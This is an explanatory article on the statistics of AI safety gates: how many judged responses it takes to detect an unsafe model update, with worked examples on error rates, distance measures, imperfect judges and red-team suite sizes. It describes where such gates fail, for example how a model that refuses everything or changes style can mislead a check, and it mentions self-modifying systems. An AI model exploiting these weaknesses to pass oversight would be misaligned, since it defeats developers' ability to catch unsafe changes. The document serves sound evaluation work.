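# How many samples it takes to detect an unsafe change to an AI model

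## What a safety gate decides and what counts as a sample

A developer who changes an AI model after testing it needs to know whether the test results still hold. A modification is any such change, including fine-tuning on new data, a routine update, compression that makes the model cheaper to run, or a change the system makes to its own parameters. The reference model is the earlier model, which has already been judged acceptable. A safety gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects the modification before it goes into use.

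Safety gates sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

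In a smaller example, a laboratory has updated an assistant. It draws prompts at random from the traffic the assistant serves, collects the updated model's responses, and pays to have each one judged acceptable or unacceptable. It can afford 3,000 judgements. From long experience, the laboratory estimates that 2% of the reference model's responses are unacceptable, and it would consider a rate of 3% unsafe. After the last judgement, it must accept or reject the update. The example assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the responses are independent of one another, which both make the laboratory's task easier.

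### Error rates

Suppose the laboratory rejects the update if 74 or more of the 3,000 responses are unacceptable. An unchanged model produces 60 unacceptable responses on average, but by chance it produces 74 or more in about 4% of runs. This is the false alarm rate, α, the probability that a test flags a model that is unchanged or safe.

A model with a true rate of 3% produces 90 unacceptable responses on average and reaches 74 in about 96% of runs. So the rule has a detection power of 96% against a rise from 2% to 3%, and a miss rate of 4%. A power figure means little without the size of the change, because the same rule with the same 3,000 responses has a power of only about 56% against a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

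The false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe modification. The safe acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a safe one. If a flag always means rejection, δ for the 3% model is the miss rate, 4%, and the safe acceptance rate for an unchanged model is 96%. But a gate also includes the decision made after the test. If managers overrule one flag in ten, the false acceptance rate rises to about 13%, while the detection power stays at 96%.

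### Total variation distance

So far each response has had one of two labels. Judges often use more categories, and the size of a change then needs a more general measure. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, where an event can be any set of outcomes. Suppose the reference model gives helpful answers to 90% of prompts, needless refusals to 8% and harmful answers to 2%, and the updated model gives 86%, 11% and 3%. The probability of a harmful answer differs by only 0.01, but the probability of "refusal or harmful answer" differs by 0.04 (14% against 10%). No other event differs by more, so the distance is 0.04. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

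This distance limits how well any test can do. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the best test between two known distributions. Unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap, any test must sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a change. With a single response, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 0.96, which is one minus the total variation distance. A test that flags the model whenever the response is a refusal or a harmful answer reaches this minimum, with 10% false alarms and 86% misses. Larger batches do better because the distance between two batches grows with their size.

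Total variation distance measures only the size of a change, though, so whether the change is for the worse has to be judged separately. The distance could be just as large if the updated model refused less and caused less harm.

### Two problems with one name

The sample complexity of a decision is the smallest number of samples with which some method can meet stated error rates. In the literature on safety gates, the term refers to two different problems, and "sample" means something different in each.

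In the laboratory's problem, a sample is one response from one modified model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition and describes a test that sends each prompt to both the reference model and the modified one. A scoring function gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example, and the test compares the two distributions of scores. It is intended for companies that keep fine-tuning their own model and want warning of drastic side effects, and for regulators that can only query a model through an interface and need to check that it still behaves like the one they certified.

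*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies the second problem, in which a system proposes one modification of itself after another. Determining whether a modification is truly safe takes a lot of work, either exhaustive simulation or a formal proof, so a simpler gate classifies it as safe or unsafe based on some of its features. The gate is a trained classifier, and each training example is a whole modification labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

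Distinguishing a model with a 3% rate of unsafe responses from one with a 2% rate takes most of the laboratory's budget. So 3,000 judged responses count as 3,000 samples in the first problem but provide only about one labelled example in the second.

The error rates also have different meanings in the two problems. In the first, the modification is fixed and the randomness comes from which responses the laboratory draws, so a false acceptance rate of 4% means that the laboratory would accept this unsafe model in 4% of repeated audits. In the second, the trained gate is fixed and the randomness comes from which modification arrives next, so 4% means that the gate accepts 4 of every 100 unsafe modifications, possibly the same 4 every time. Total variation distance also changes meaning, from the distance between two models' responses to the distance between the features of safe and unsafe modifications.

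The two kinds of sample also differ in how much more data can help. More responses make the verdict on this model more certain, with no limit in principle. More labelled modifications improve the classifier, but no number of them will help it separate safe and unsafe modifications that look alike in the features it uses.

### Which way the gate leans when data are few

A gate needs a default decision for when the evidence is inconclusive. The test of Richter and colleagues starts from the hypothesis that behaviour has changed by no more than a tolerance ε, and it raises a flag only on strong evidence to the contrary. A gate built on this test therefore passes the model by default.

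In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) require the developer to declare, before training, the region of inputs where the update is supposed to alter the model's decisions. The update is certified only if an audit shows that it alters at most a small share of decisions outside that region. The audit counts every changed decision there against the update, whether the change is harmful or an improvement. They also found that some tolerance is unavoidable, because grouping the inputs into different batches altered 0.7% of one unchanged model's decisions and nearly 1% of another's.

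A gate's default decision hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it largely determines the result when there are only 20 responses. For example, one gate for the assistant might pass the update unless the data show that the rate of unsafe responses has risen above 2%, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Another might reject the update unless the data show that the rate is below 3%, with a false acceptance rate of at most 5%.

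| Responses | Default | Accepts if unacceptable responses number | Chance of accepting a 2% model | Chance of accepting a 3% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pass | 2 or fewer | 99% | 98% |
| 20 | Reject | (never accepts) | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | Pass | 73 or fewer | 96% | 4% |
| 3,000 | Reject | 74 or fewer | 97% | 5% |

An unchanged model produces two or more bad responses out of 20 in 6% of runs, which is too often for the first gate to block at two, so the threshold has to be three. At that threshold, even a model with a rate of 10%, five times the reference rate, passes about two times in three.

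The second gate has the opposite problem, because it has to reject even a model that never fails. A model that fails 3% of the time gives 20 clean responses in a row in 54% of runs, so accepting every clean record would push false acceptances far above 5%. The gate could instead accept a random 9% of clean records, but few laboratories would want to defend that. By the zero-failure formula for rare behaviour, 20 clean responses rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%.

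At 3,000 responses the two gates have practically the same threshold, so the choice of default matters mainly with smaller samples, where it decides who bears the risk of thin evidence. If a gate passes updates by default, a developer who tests less passes more often, which is an awkward incentive if the developer also chooses the sample size. If it blocks them by default, a developer who wants a release has to collect enough data. But blocking by default can also delay an update that repairs a fault, leaving the faulty reference model in service. Richter and colleagues offer their test as a screening tool to show where a full evaluation is worthwhile, and passing by default seems reasonable for that purpose. For a final decision on a risky system, blocking by default seems easier to justify. OpenAI takes this position on training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing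 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The default also determines which error is the type I error, the one a statistician guards against first. A type I error is rejecting the starting hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is keeping it when it is false. The type I error is therefore a false alarm under the first default and a false acceptance under the second. Both papers use α for the type I error rate, so the 5% in Richter and colleagues limits false alarms, while the 5% in Usama and Qadir limits false certificates. The first thing to check when comparing sample sizes across papers is which error α limits.

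### Upper bounds, lower bounds and asymptotic results

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples for which there exists a test that keeps both errors within their limits. Finding one test that works with 500 samples, for example, proves an upper bound of 500. Proving a lower bound is harder because the proof has to cover every possible test, including those that nobody has invented.

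Usama and Qadir give the number of samples needed to certify an update that changes nothing outside its declared region, with a tolerance of 2% and at most a 5% chance of a false certificate. Their first method needs 451 samples. It stays valid however often the auditor looks at the data, and it covers every tolerance at once. Their second method needs 172 samples and targets a single tolerance fixed in advance. The lower bound is 149.

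The number 149 comes from simple arithmetic. A model that alters 2% of decisions has a 5.03% chance of producing 148 unaltered decisions in a row. Any procedure that certifies a model after 148 clean samples, however well designed, would therefore certify this one slightly too often. With 149 samples, the probability drops to 4.93%.

The second method can certify at this tolerance with 172 samples. An auditor who knew only the first method would fail with 300, and might wrongly conclude that no method could work with so few. Scrivens makes the same mistake in a formal derivation by treating the number of labelled examples that a standard guarantee shows is enough for a trained gate as the number the gate requires.

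Asymptotic results describe what happens as some quantity grows without end, and they come in two sorts. One gives the rate at which errors shrink as the number of samples goes to infinity. Pensia and colleagues warn that such results give no concrete guarantee for a finite sample, and they show an example where the prediction is wrong. In a numerical version of that example, some models never fail, others fail on 1% of prompts, and an auditor wants an overall error of one in ten thousand. The auditor needs 230 responses if only one model in a thousand is the failing kind, but 917 if only one in a thousand is the clean kind. The asymptotic formula gives the same answer for both, because in the limit it no longer matters which kind is rare.

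The other sort is the asymptotic impossibility result, which concerns an endless series of decisions. Scrivens proves one about gates that classify modifications under a risk schedule, which sets the false acceptance rate allowed at each step. If the schedule shrinks fast enough and safe and unsafe modifications overlap in their features, the expected number of safe modifications that the gate ever accepts is finite. More training data for the gate would not change this, because the theorem applies even to the best possible classifier. The theorem has no bearing on whether 3,000 responses are enough to judge a single update.

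## How many samples a known change requires

The laboratory's task is easiest if it knows exactly which change to look for. Suppose the reference model's responses follow a known distribution P, a changed model's responses would follow a known distribution Q, and the laboratory only has to decide which of the two produced its batch. In a real gate, the laboratory rarely knows Q, but any harder version of the task needs at least as many samples as this one.

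### The best possible test

The likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the observed batch under Q by its probability under P, and flags the model if the ratio exceeds a threshold. In the laboratory's case, an unacceptable response has probability 3% under Q and 2% under P, so each one multiplies the ratio by 1.5. Each acceptable response multiplies it by 97/98. The laboratory put its threshold at 74 unacceptable responses out of 3,000, where the ratio is almost exactly 1.

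According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate as the likelihood-ratio test has a lower miss rate. Any test amounts to a list of the batches it flags. Adding a batch to the list raises the false alarm rate by the batch's probability under P, and raises the power (one minus the miss rate) by its probability under Q. The likelihood-ratio test gets the most power for a given false alarm rate because it lists the batches with the highest ratio of Q probability to P probability first and stops when it reaches that rate.

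With only two labels, the ratio depends only on the number of unacceptable responses, and it rises with that number for every Q above 2%. So a threshold of 74 is the best choice at its false alarm rate whether the new rate is 2.5%, 3% or 10%. The laboratory needs Q to calculate the test's power, but not to run the test. With three labels, it also needs Q to choose the best test, because the best test for extra refusals is not the best test for extra harm.

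### A floor under the two errors

The limit that total variation distance sets for a single response has a counterpart for whole batches. Let A be the set of batches that a test flags. Write Pⁿ and Qⁿ for the distributions of a whole batch of n responses. The false alarm rate is Pⁿ(A) and the miss rate is 1 − Qⁿ(A), so they add up to 1 − (Qⁿ(A) − Pⁿ(A)). The difference in brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two batch distributions. Therefore

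false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ).

A likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 1 reaches this floor exactly.

The inequality is the core of Le Cam's two-point method, the standard way to prove a lower bound. The method compares two possibilities that call for different decisions but produce similar data. A gate that works for every model has to work for those two, so it needs at least as many samples as they require. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) extends the method from decisions to measurements. If an estimate of a model's risk falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between two possible values, it is off by at least half the gap between them. The difficulty of telling two models apart therefore also limits how accurately anyone can measure their risk.

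The distance between whole batches is awkward to compute, so Srivastava bounds it by drawing the two models' responses in pairs. If the distance for one response is τ, we can draw each pair so that its two responses match with probability 1 − τ. All n pairs then match with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, and when they do, no test can tell the models apart. The two errors therefore add up to at least (1 − τ)ⁿ. For the laboratory, τ is 0.01, so keeping the total error to 10% requires at least 230 responses. This bound is correct but not much help, because the real requirement is more than ten times as large.

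### Overlap and Hellinger distance

A better measure is the overlap of the two distributions, also called the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = Σ √(P(x)Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses x. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap. The squared Hellinger distance, H², is 1 − BC. What makes the overlap useful is that it multiplies: two batches of n independent responses have an overlap of BCⁿ. Total variation distance has no such rule.

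The overlap limits the best total error from both sides. That error is the sum, over all possible batches, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never above their geometric mean, so the best total error is at most BCⁿ. For the other side, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the sum of the smaller probabilities times the sum of the larger ones is at least BC²ⁿ. The larger ones add up to at most 2, so the total error is at least BC²ⁿ/2. Let e be the total error that the laboratory will tolerate (not the base of natural logarithms). Solving for n gives

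ln(1/(2e)) / (2 ln(1/BC)) ≤ n ≤ ln(1/e) / ln(1/BC),

where n is the smallest number of responses with which some test can do it.

For a rise from 2% to 3%, BC is 0.99948. With a total error of 10%, the limits are 1,554 and 4,445. A direct calculation for 5% false alarms and 5% misses gives about 2,610. The range is wide, but it took one line of arithmetic, and the same line works for any number of labels. (The upper limit guarantees only the total, so a laboratory that insists on an even split may need slightly more.)

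In the earlier three-label example, where refusals rise along with harmful answers, the limits fall to 418 and 1,196 because the third label adds evidence. Merging labels can only lose evidence. Most of the extra evidence here comes from the refusals, though, so a flag would be weak evidence of a rise in harmful answers.

The number of samples needed also depends on how a test combines the responses. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, compare the likelihood-ratio test with a rule that guesses the source of each response separately and then takes a majority vote. In their analysis, the sufficient sample size grows with the inverse of their distance measure for the likelihood-ratio test and with the inverse square for the vote. The vote does far worse than that for the laboratory, because every acceptable response is very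 weak evidence for the reference model, and about 97% of responses are acceptable even from the worse model. The vote therefore picks the reference model practically every time, however large the batch. Their proof does not account for such cases because it assumes that single-response errors are independent and occur at the same rate whichever model is the source.

### Why total variation distance does not settle the number

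A change that raises unacceptable responses from 0% to 1% and one that raises them from 50% to 51% can both have a total variation distance of 0.01.

In the first case, a single unacceptable response proves that the model has changed, so the test never raises a false alarm. It misses the change only if all n responses are clean, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at 299 responses. In the second case, each response is close to a coin toss, so the change is detectable only when the random variation in the average is well below one percentage point. With 5% false alarms and 95% power, that takes about 27,000 responses, or about 90 times as many.

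The Hellinger distance reflects this difference. *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* gives the general relation between the two distances, which is τ²/2 ≤ H² ≤ τ with H² defined as above.

The inequality printed in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022) is TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV, because that paper defines H² without the factor of ½.

The required number of responses is roughly proportional to 1/H², so for a given τ it can range from about 1/τ to about 1/τ². The rise from 50% to 51% has an H² of 0.00005, the lowest possible for a τ of 0.01. The rise from 0% to 1% has an H² of 0.005, a hundred times as much, and the laboratory's rise from 2% to 3% is in between, at 0.0005. A claim that a test "detects a distance of 0.01" with some number of samples therefore means little without the baseline rate.

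### When one error has to be rarer than the other

Hellinger distance treats P and Q alike, but a laboratory may fear a false acceptance far more than a false alarm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

D(P‖Q) is the average evidence against Q, on a logarithmic scale, that one response from P provides. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if the false alarm limit stays fixed while n grows, the best achievable miss rate shrinks roughly like exp(−n·D(P‖Q)). For the laboratory, D(P‖Q) is 0.00194, which suggests that about 1,540 responses bring the miss rate down to 5%. The direct calculation gave 2,610, because the lemma is an asymptotic result and is still inaccurate at this sample size.

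When both errors must shrink together, the relevant rate is the Chernoff information, the largest value of −ln Σ P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ) for any λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to ½ gives ln(1/BC), so the rate calculated from the overlap can be too low. For a rise from 0% to 1%, it is half the Chernoff information.

Neither rate gives the number of responses needed to meet a strict limit on one error with a finite batch. Up to constant factors, that number lies between ln(1/a)/H² and ln(1/b)/H², where a is the looser of the two error limits and b the stricter. With limits of 5% and 0.01%, the two ends differ by a factor of about three. Pensia and colleagues found a formula that is correct up to a constant factor for all limits up to one in eight, provided the two distributions are not too far apart. It replaces the equally weighted overlap with a tilted one, Σ P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ), where λ depends on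 how unequal the limits are. If the stricter limit is no smaller than roughly the square of the looser one (5% and 0.25%, say), the tilt is unnecessary and ln(1/b)/H² is correct up to a constant factor.

Which error limit is made stricter matters most when the behaviour was absent before. For a rise from 0% to 1%, a stricter false alarm limit requires no extra responses, because the test never raises a false alarm, but cutting the miss rate from 5% to 0.1% increases the number of responses needed from 299 to 688. For the laboratory, the two choices require similar numbers: about 5,740 responses for 5% false alarms and 0.1% misses, and about 5,090 for 0.1% false alarms and 5% misses. The formula of Pensia and colleagues holds only up to constant factors, so it is better for comparing test designs than for deciding how many responses to collect.

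### What 3,000 responses can detect

For a budget, a power calculation for rates is simpler. Let p be the baseline rate and q the raised rate. The share of unacceptable responses in a batch varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n) for the reference model and √(q(1−q)/n) for the worse one. A false alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above p. For 80% power, q has to lie 0.842 of its own standard deviations above the threshold. Adding the two distances and solving for n gives

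n = (1.645 √(p(1−p)) + 0.842 √(q(1−q)))² / (q − p)².

This assumes that the laboratory knows the baseline exactly. If it has to estimate the baseline from fresh responses, it needs a batch from each model, and the comparison includes the uncertainty in both estimates.

| Baseline | Raised rate | Responses with a known baseline | Responses from each model otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,830 | 6,100 |
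| 1% | 2% | 790 | 1,830 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 5,230 | 10,880 |
| 2% | 3% | 1,400 | 3,010 |
| 50% | 51% | 15,450 | 30,910 |

If the baseline is known to be 2%, a sample of 3,000 responses is enough to detect a rise to about 2.7% with 80% power. If the baseline were 1%, the same sample would be enough to detect a rise to about 1.5%. Detecting a rise half as large takes nearly four times as many responses.

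The laboratory's 2% is an estimate "from long experience", and its precision depends on how many responses were judged. If it comes from 30,000 earlier judgements, with the same judge and similar traffic, it adds only about 10% to the variance of the comparison. If the laboratory has no usable records and splits its budget into 1,500 responses from each model, its power to detect a 3% model falls to about 54%.

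Sending the same prompts to both models reduces the number of prompts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because models tend to do badly on the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel. If the two models' scores on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the laboratory needs about 1,530 prompts instead of 3,010, although it still needs two judgements per prompt. Miller's worked example gives 969 questions for a three-point difference, but it uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. The stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which reduces the number to 727.

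The count also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates how many items it takes to show that a judge changes its verdicts more often than its ordinary 5% rate of random flips. Detecting an excess of five percentage points takes 185 items, and detecting an excess of three takes 477. Both figures are for a two-sided test, which also checks for a decrease. A one-sided test, like the laboratory's, would need only about 150 items for the five-point excess.

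All these formulas treat the share of unacceptable responses as normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem, for fewer than a few hundred datapoints. When the behaviour is rare, the approximation can be off even with larger samples, because its accuracy depends on the number of unacceptable responses. If 1% of a model's responses are unacceptable, a batch of 790 contains about eight of them, and an exact binomial calculation raises the required sample size by roughly a tenth.

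### Repeated responses to one prompt

Here n counts independent responses. Suppose the laboratory has only 300 prompts and collects ten responses to each. A prompt that draws one bad response will probably draw another, so the 3,000 judgements contain less information than judgements of responses to 3,000 separate prompts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss from correlated responses by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent responses. Nothing is lost if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, ten responses to the same prompt provide only as much information as one.

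A study of refusals suggests that ρ can be high. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same verdict all 20 times, and most of the others got one verdict much more often than any other. If partial answers count as compliance, the average prompt had 97% of its responses on the same side, either refusal or compliance, even though about 17% of all responses were not refusals. These figures imply a ρ of at least about 0.75.

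At that value, the laboratory's ten responses to each of 300 prompts have a design effect of 7.75 and provide about as much information as 390 independent ones. The smallest rise it can detect with 80% power goes from 2.7% to about 4%. The value for ordinary traffic could be quite different, since Larsen chose prompts that ask for harm.

Larsen nevertheless recommends repeating each prompt unless the temperature is zero, with three responses at low temperature and more at higher temperatures. For one of the models, a single response at temperature 1.0 matched the majority verdict on its prompt 90.3% of the time, and three responses matched it 94.8% of the time. The true agreement is probably lower, because the samples were drawn from the same five responses that determined the majority verdict.

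The recommendation is sound for a gate that has to label each prompt, such as one that rejects a model if any prompt on a fixed list usually gets through. The laboratory wants an average rate, which one response per prompt estimates without bias, however much the responses to a prompt vary. Miller's variance formula also supports using one response per prompt, because repeats reduce only the variance that comes from the model's randomness, while new prompts reduce all of it. The best use of 3,000 judgements is therefore one response to each of 3,000 prompts, and repeats make sense only when prompts are scarce.

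Prompts can be near-copies without being identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects a model's score on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation ρ between results on problems from the same template was 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software repository, ρ was typically only 0.03, but even then 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

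So ρ has to be estimated from data, and a batch with very few sources is not enough to estimate it. Qiu used earlier results instead, and a laboratory with records of its reference model could do the same. The textbook formula still understated the growth in standard deviation on the mathematics problems by 13% to 21%, because the problems were drawn without replacement from a small pool. A version of the formula that accounted for this was accurate to within about 1%.

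Ignoring such groups can make results look much more precise than they are. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignores the grouping, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a language model's judgements, 8,387 observations on 63 items gave less precision than 900 independent ones would.

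### Judges that make mistakes

An imperfect judge shrinks the change that the laboratory can see. Its sensitivity is the share of unacceptable responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. With a true rate p, the judge flags a share

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

of all responses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that a true difference between two models therefore reaches the data multiplied by J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. They report two judges of safety violations with a J of 0.61 and 0.49.

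Since n depends on the inverse square of the difference, the usual rule of thumb is that using a judge multiplies n by 1/J². This works when the behaviour is common, but gives much too small a number when it is rare, because the judge's false positives add noise. The table applies the power formula to the laboratory's rise from 2% to 3%, with a known visible baseline, 5% false alarms and 80% power. The second judge is hypothetical, and the last two are from Collot and colleagues.

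| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Responses by the 1/J² rule | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.89 | 1,760 | 2,320 |
| 76% | 85% | 0.61 | 3,760 | 22,800 |
| 57% | 92% | 0.49 | 5,820 | 21,400 |

A judge with 85% specificity wrongly flags about 440 of the 3,000 responses from an unchanged model and correctly flags about 46. The extra bad responses from a worse model are hard to detect among so many false flags. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the higher J, but here the judge with the lower J needs slightly fewer responses, because specificity matters more than sensitivity when the behaviour is rare.

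The laboratory can estimate the true rate from the visible one. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges, subtracts the false-positive rate from the visible rate and divides the result by J. This removes the bias but magnifies the noise by a factor of 1/J, so it does not restore any power.

It also requires the laboratory to know the judge's error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate these rates from a small set of human-labelled responses and widen the test's margin to allow for the uncertainty. If the judge with 99% specificity has been checked on 1,000 acceptable responses, its false positive rate is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points, while the change to detect is only 0.9 points in the judge's verdicts. With 100 checked responses, the uncertainty is one point.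 Running the judge on more responses without human labels does not reduce this uncertainty.

Comparing the two models' visible rates directly avoids the problem if the judge makes the same errors on both, but it may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a biology test in which two judges marked one model's answers much more accurately than another's. The true difference between the models was 4.8 points, but both the raw comparison and the Rogan–Gladen correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The same could happen to the laboratory if the update changes the assistant's style. If that change raised the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the visible rate would rise by about one point with no change in safety, and a larger batch would only make the false alarm more certain.

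## When the unsafe behaviour is rare

The laboratory worries about some behaviours even at rates far below 2%. Suppose the reference model has never given usable instructions for making a weapon, and the laboratory would consider the update unsafe if the updated model did so in one response out of a thousand. At that rate, most batches of a few hundred responses contain no instance, so the laboratory needs to know what it can conclude from seeing none.

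### What a clean record proves

Let ε be the rate of the behaviour and m the number of independent responses, so that all m are clean with probability (1 − ε)^m. To keep this probability at or below η, the laboratory needs

m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/η) / ε.

With ε = 0.001 and η = 5%, the exact formula gives 2,995 responses, so the budget of 3,000 is only just enough. Srivastava gives 2,996 because the approximation runs slightly high. The number required rises to 4,603 if η is lowered to 1%, or to 29,956 if η stays at 5% but the rate is one in 10,000. With the original ε and η, a judge that misses one bad response in ten raises it to about 3,330.

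The same formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour when every sampled response is clean. With m clean responses, the bound is about 3/m at 95% confidence, since ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean responses, the bound is 0.1%.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the rule of three to batches with some bad responses. After k bad responses out of m, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer bad responses would have a 5% probability. With k = 0 this is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), the exact form of the rule. One bad response in 3,000 raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. The bound holds at least 95% of the time at any sample size, because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. Some papers report a two-sided interval, which keeps half of the 5% for the lower end. *Sound Probabilistic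 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of interval, and by its formula 3,000 clean responses rule out only rates above 0.12%.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-sided bound to control software that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The customer accepts the software only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within a set limit. The tester restarts the simulator with new random conditions for each run, so that the runs are independent. A run counts as a failure if the software breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, because otherwise software that ended every run early would look perfectly safe. Similarly, an update that refuses every request would look perfectly safe to the laboratory if only unsafe responses counted as failures.

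A test that allows no failures will sometimes reject a good model. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, a tenth of the limit, still produces at least one bad response in 26% of batches of 3,000. The laboratory can accept more of these models by allowing a few failures, but then it needs a larger batch. Each gate in this table has at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of its responses.

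| Failures allowed | Responses needed (rounded) | Chance of accepting a 0.05% model | Chance of accepting a 0.01% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 22 | 31,400 | 95% | over 99.9% |

So the budget is enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, but distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%, with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, takes about ten times as many responses.

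### How much red-team suites prove

A red-team suite is a fixed set of prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated, for each of eight widely used suites, the probability that an unsafe model would produce no harmful outputs. Kaur calls this probability false certification. It is the false acceptance rate of a gate that accepts a model only if it produces no harmful outputs. Kaur used only the number of prompts in each suite, assumed the same harm rates for all eight, and did not run any models.

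The table shows five of the suites, with the laboratory's budget for comparison. The smaller entries follow from the same formula.

| Suite | Prompts | False certification at a 1% harm rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
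| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| The laboratory's budget | 3,000 | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 74.1% |

The arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear which column applies to a given model. Prompts that ask for harm outright should produce more failures than ordinary traffic, so the true rate on such a suite may be well above 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are larger than that. XSTest and SafetyBench also measure something else. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test for needless refusals, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite them for the same kind of safety claim. Overall, current suites are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare ones.

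A false certification rate of 5% does not mean that a model with a clean record has a 5% chance of being unsafe. That chance also depends on how likely an unsafe model was before the test. Kaur compares an unsafe rate p with a safe rate half as high. A clean record of n responses multiplies the odds of the unsafe rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the multiplier is 0.22. If the laboratory thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, it should still put the chance that the model has the unsafe rate at 18%. How small the multiplier has to be depends on how bad each of the two errors is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the starting odds are even, the gate should accept the model only if the multiplier is 1/100 or less. That takes 9,204 clean responses.

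The same method shows how much evidence a single failure provides. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, and a clean record (no harmful outputs) multiplies them by 0.77. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a seventh of what they were, because that rate would normally produce about five. Kaur describes this as a clean record being stronger evidence than a single failure, though here both are evidence for the lower rate. One reproduced failure is enough to show that the model can produce the output at all, while a clean record is almost no evidence about whether it can.

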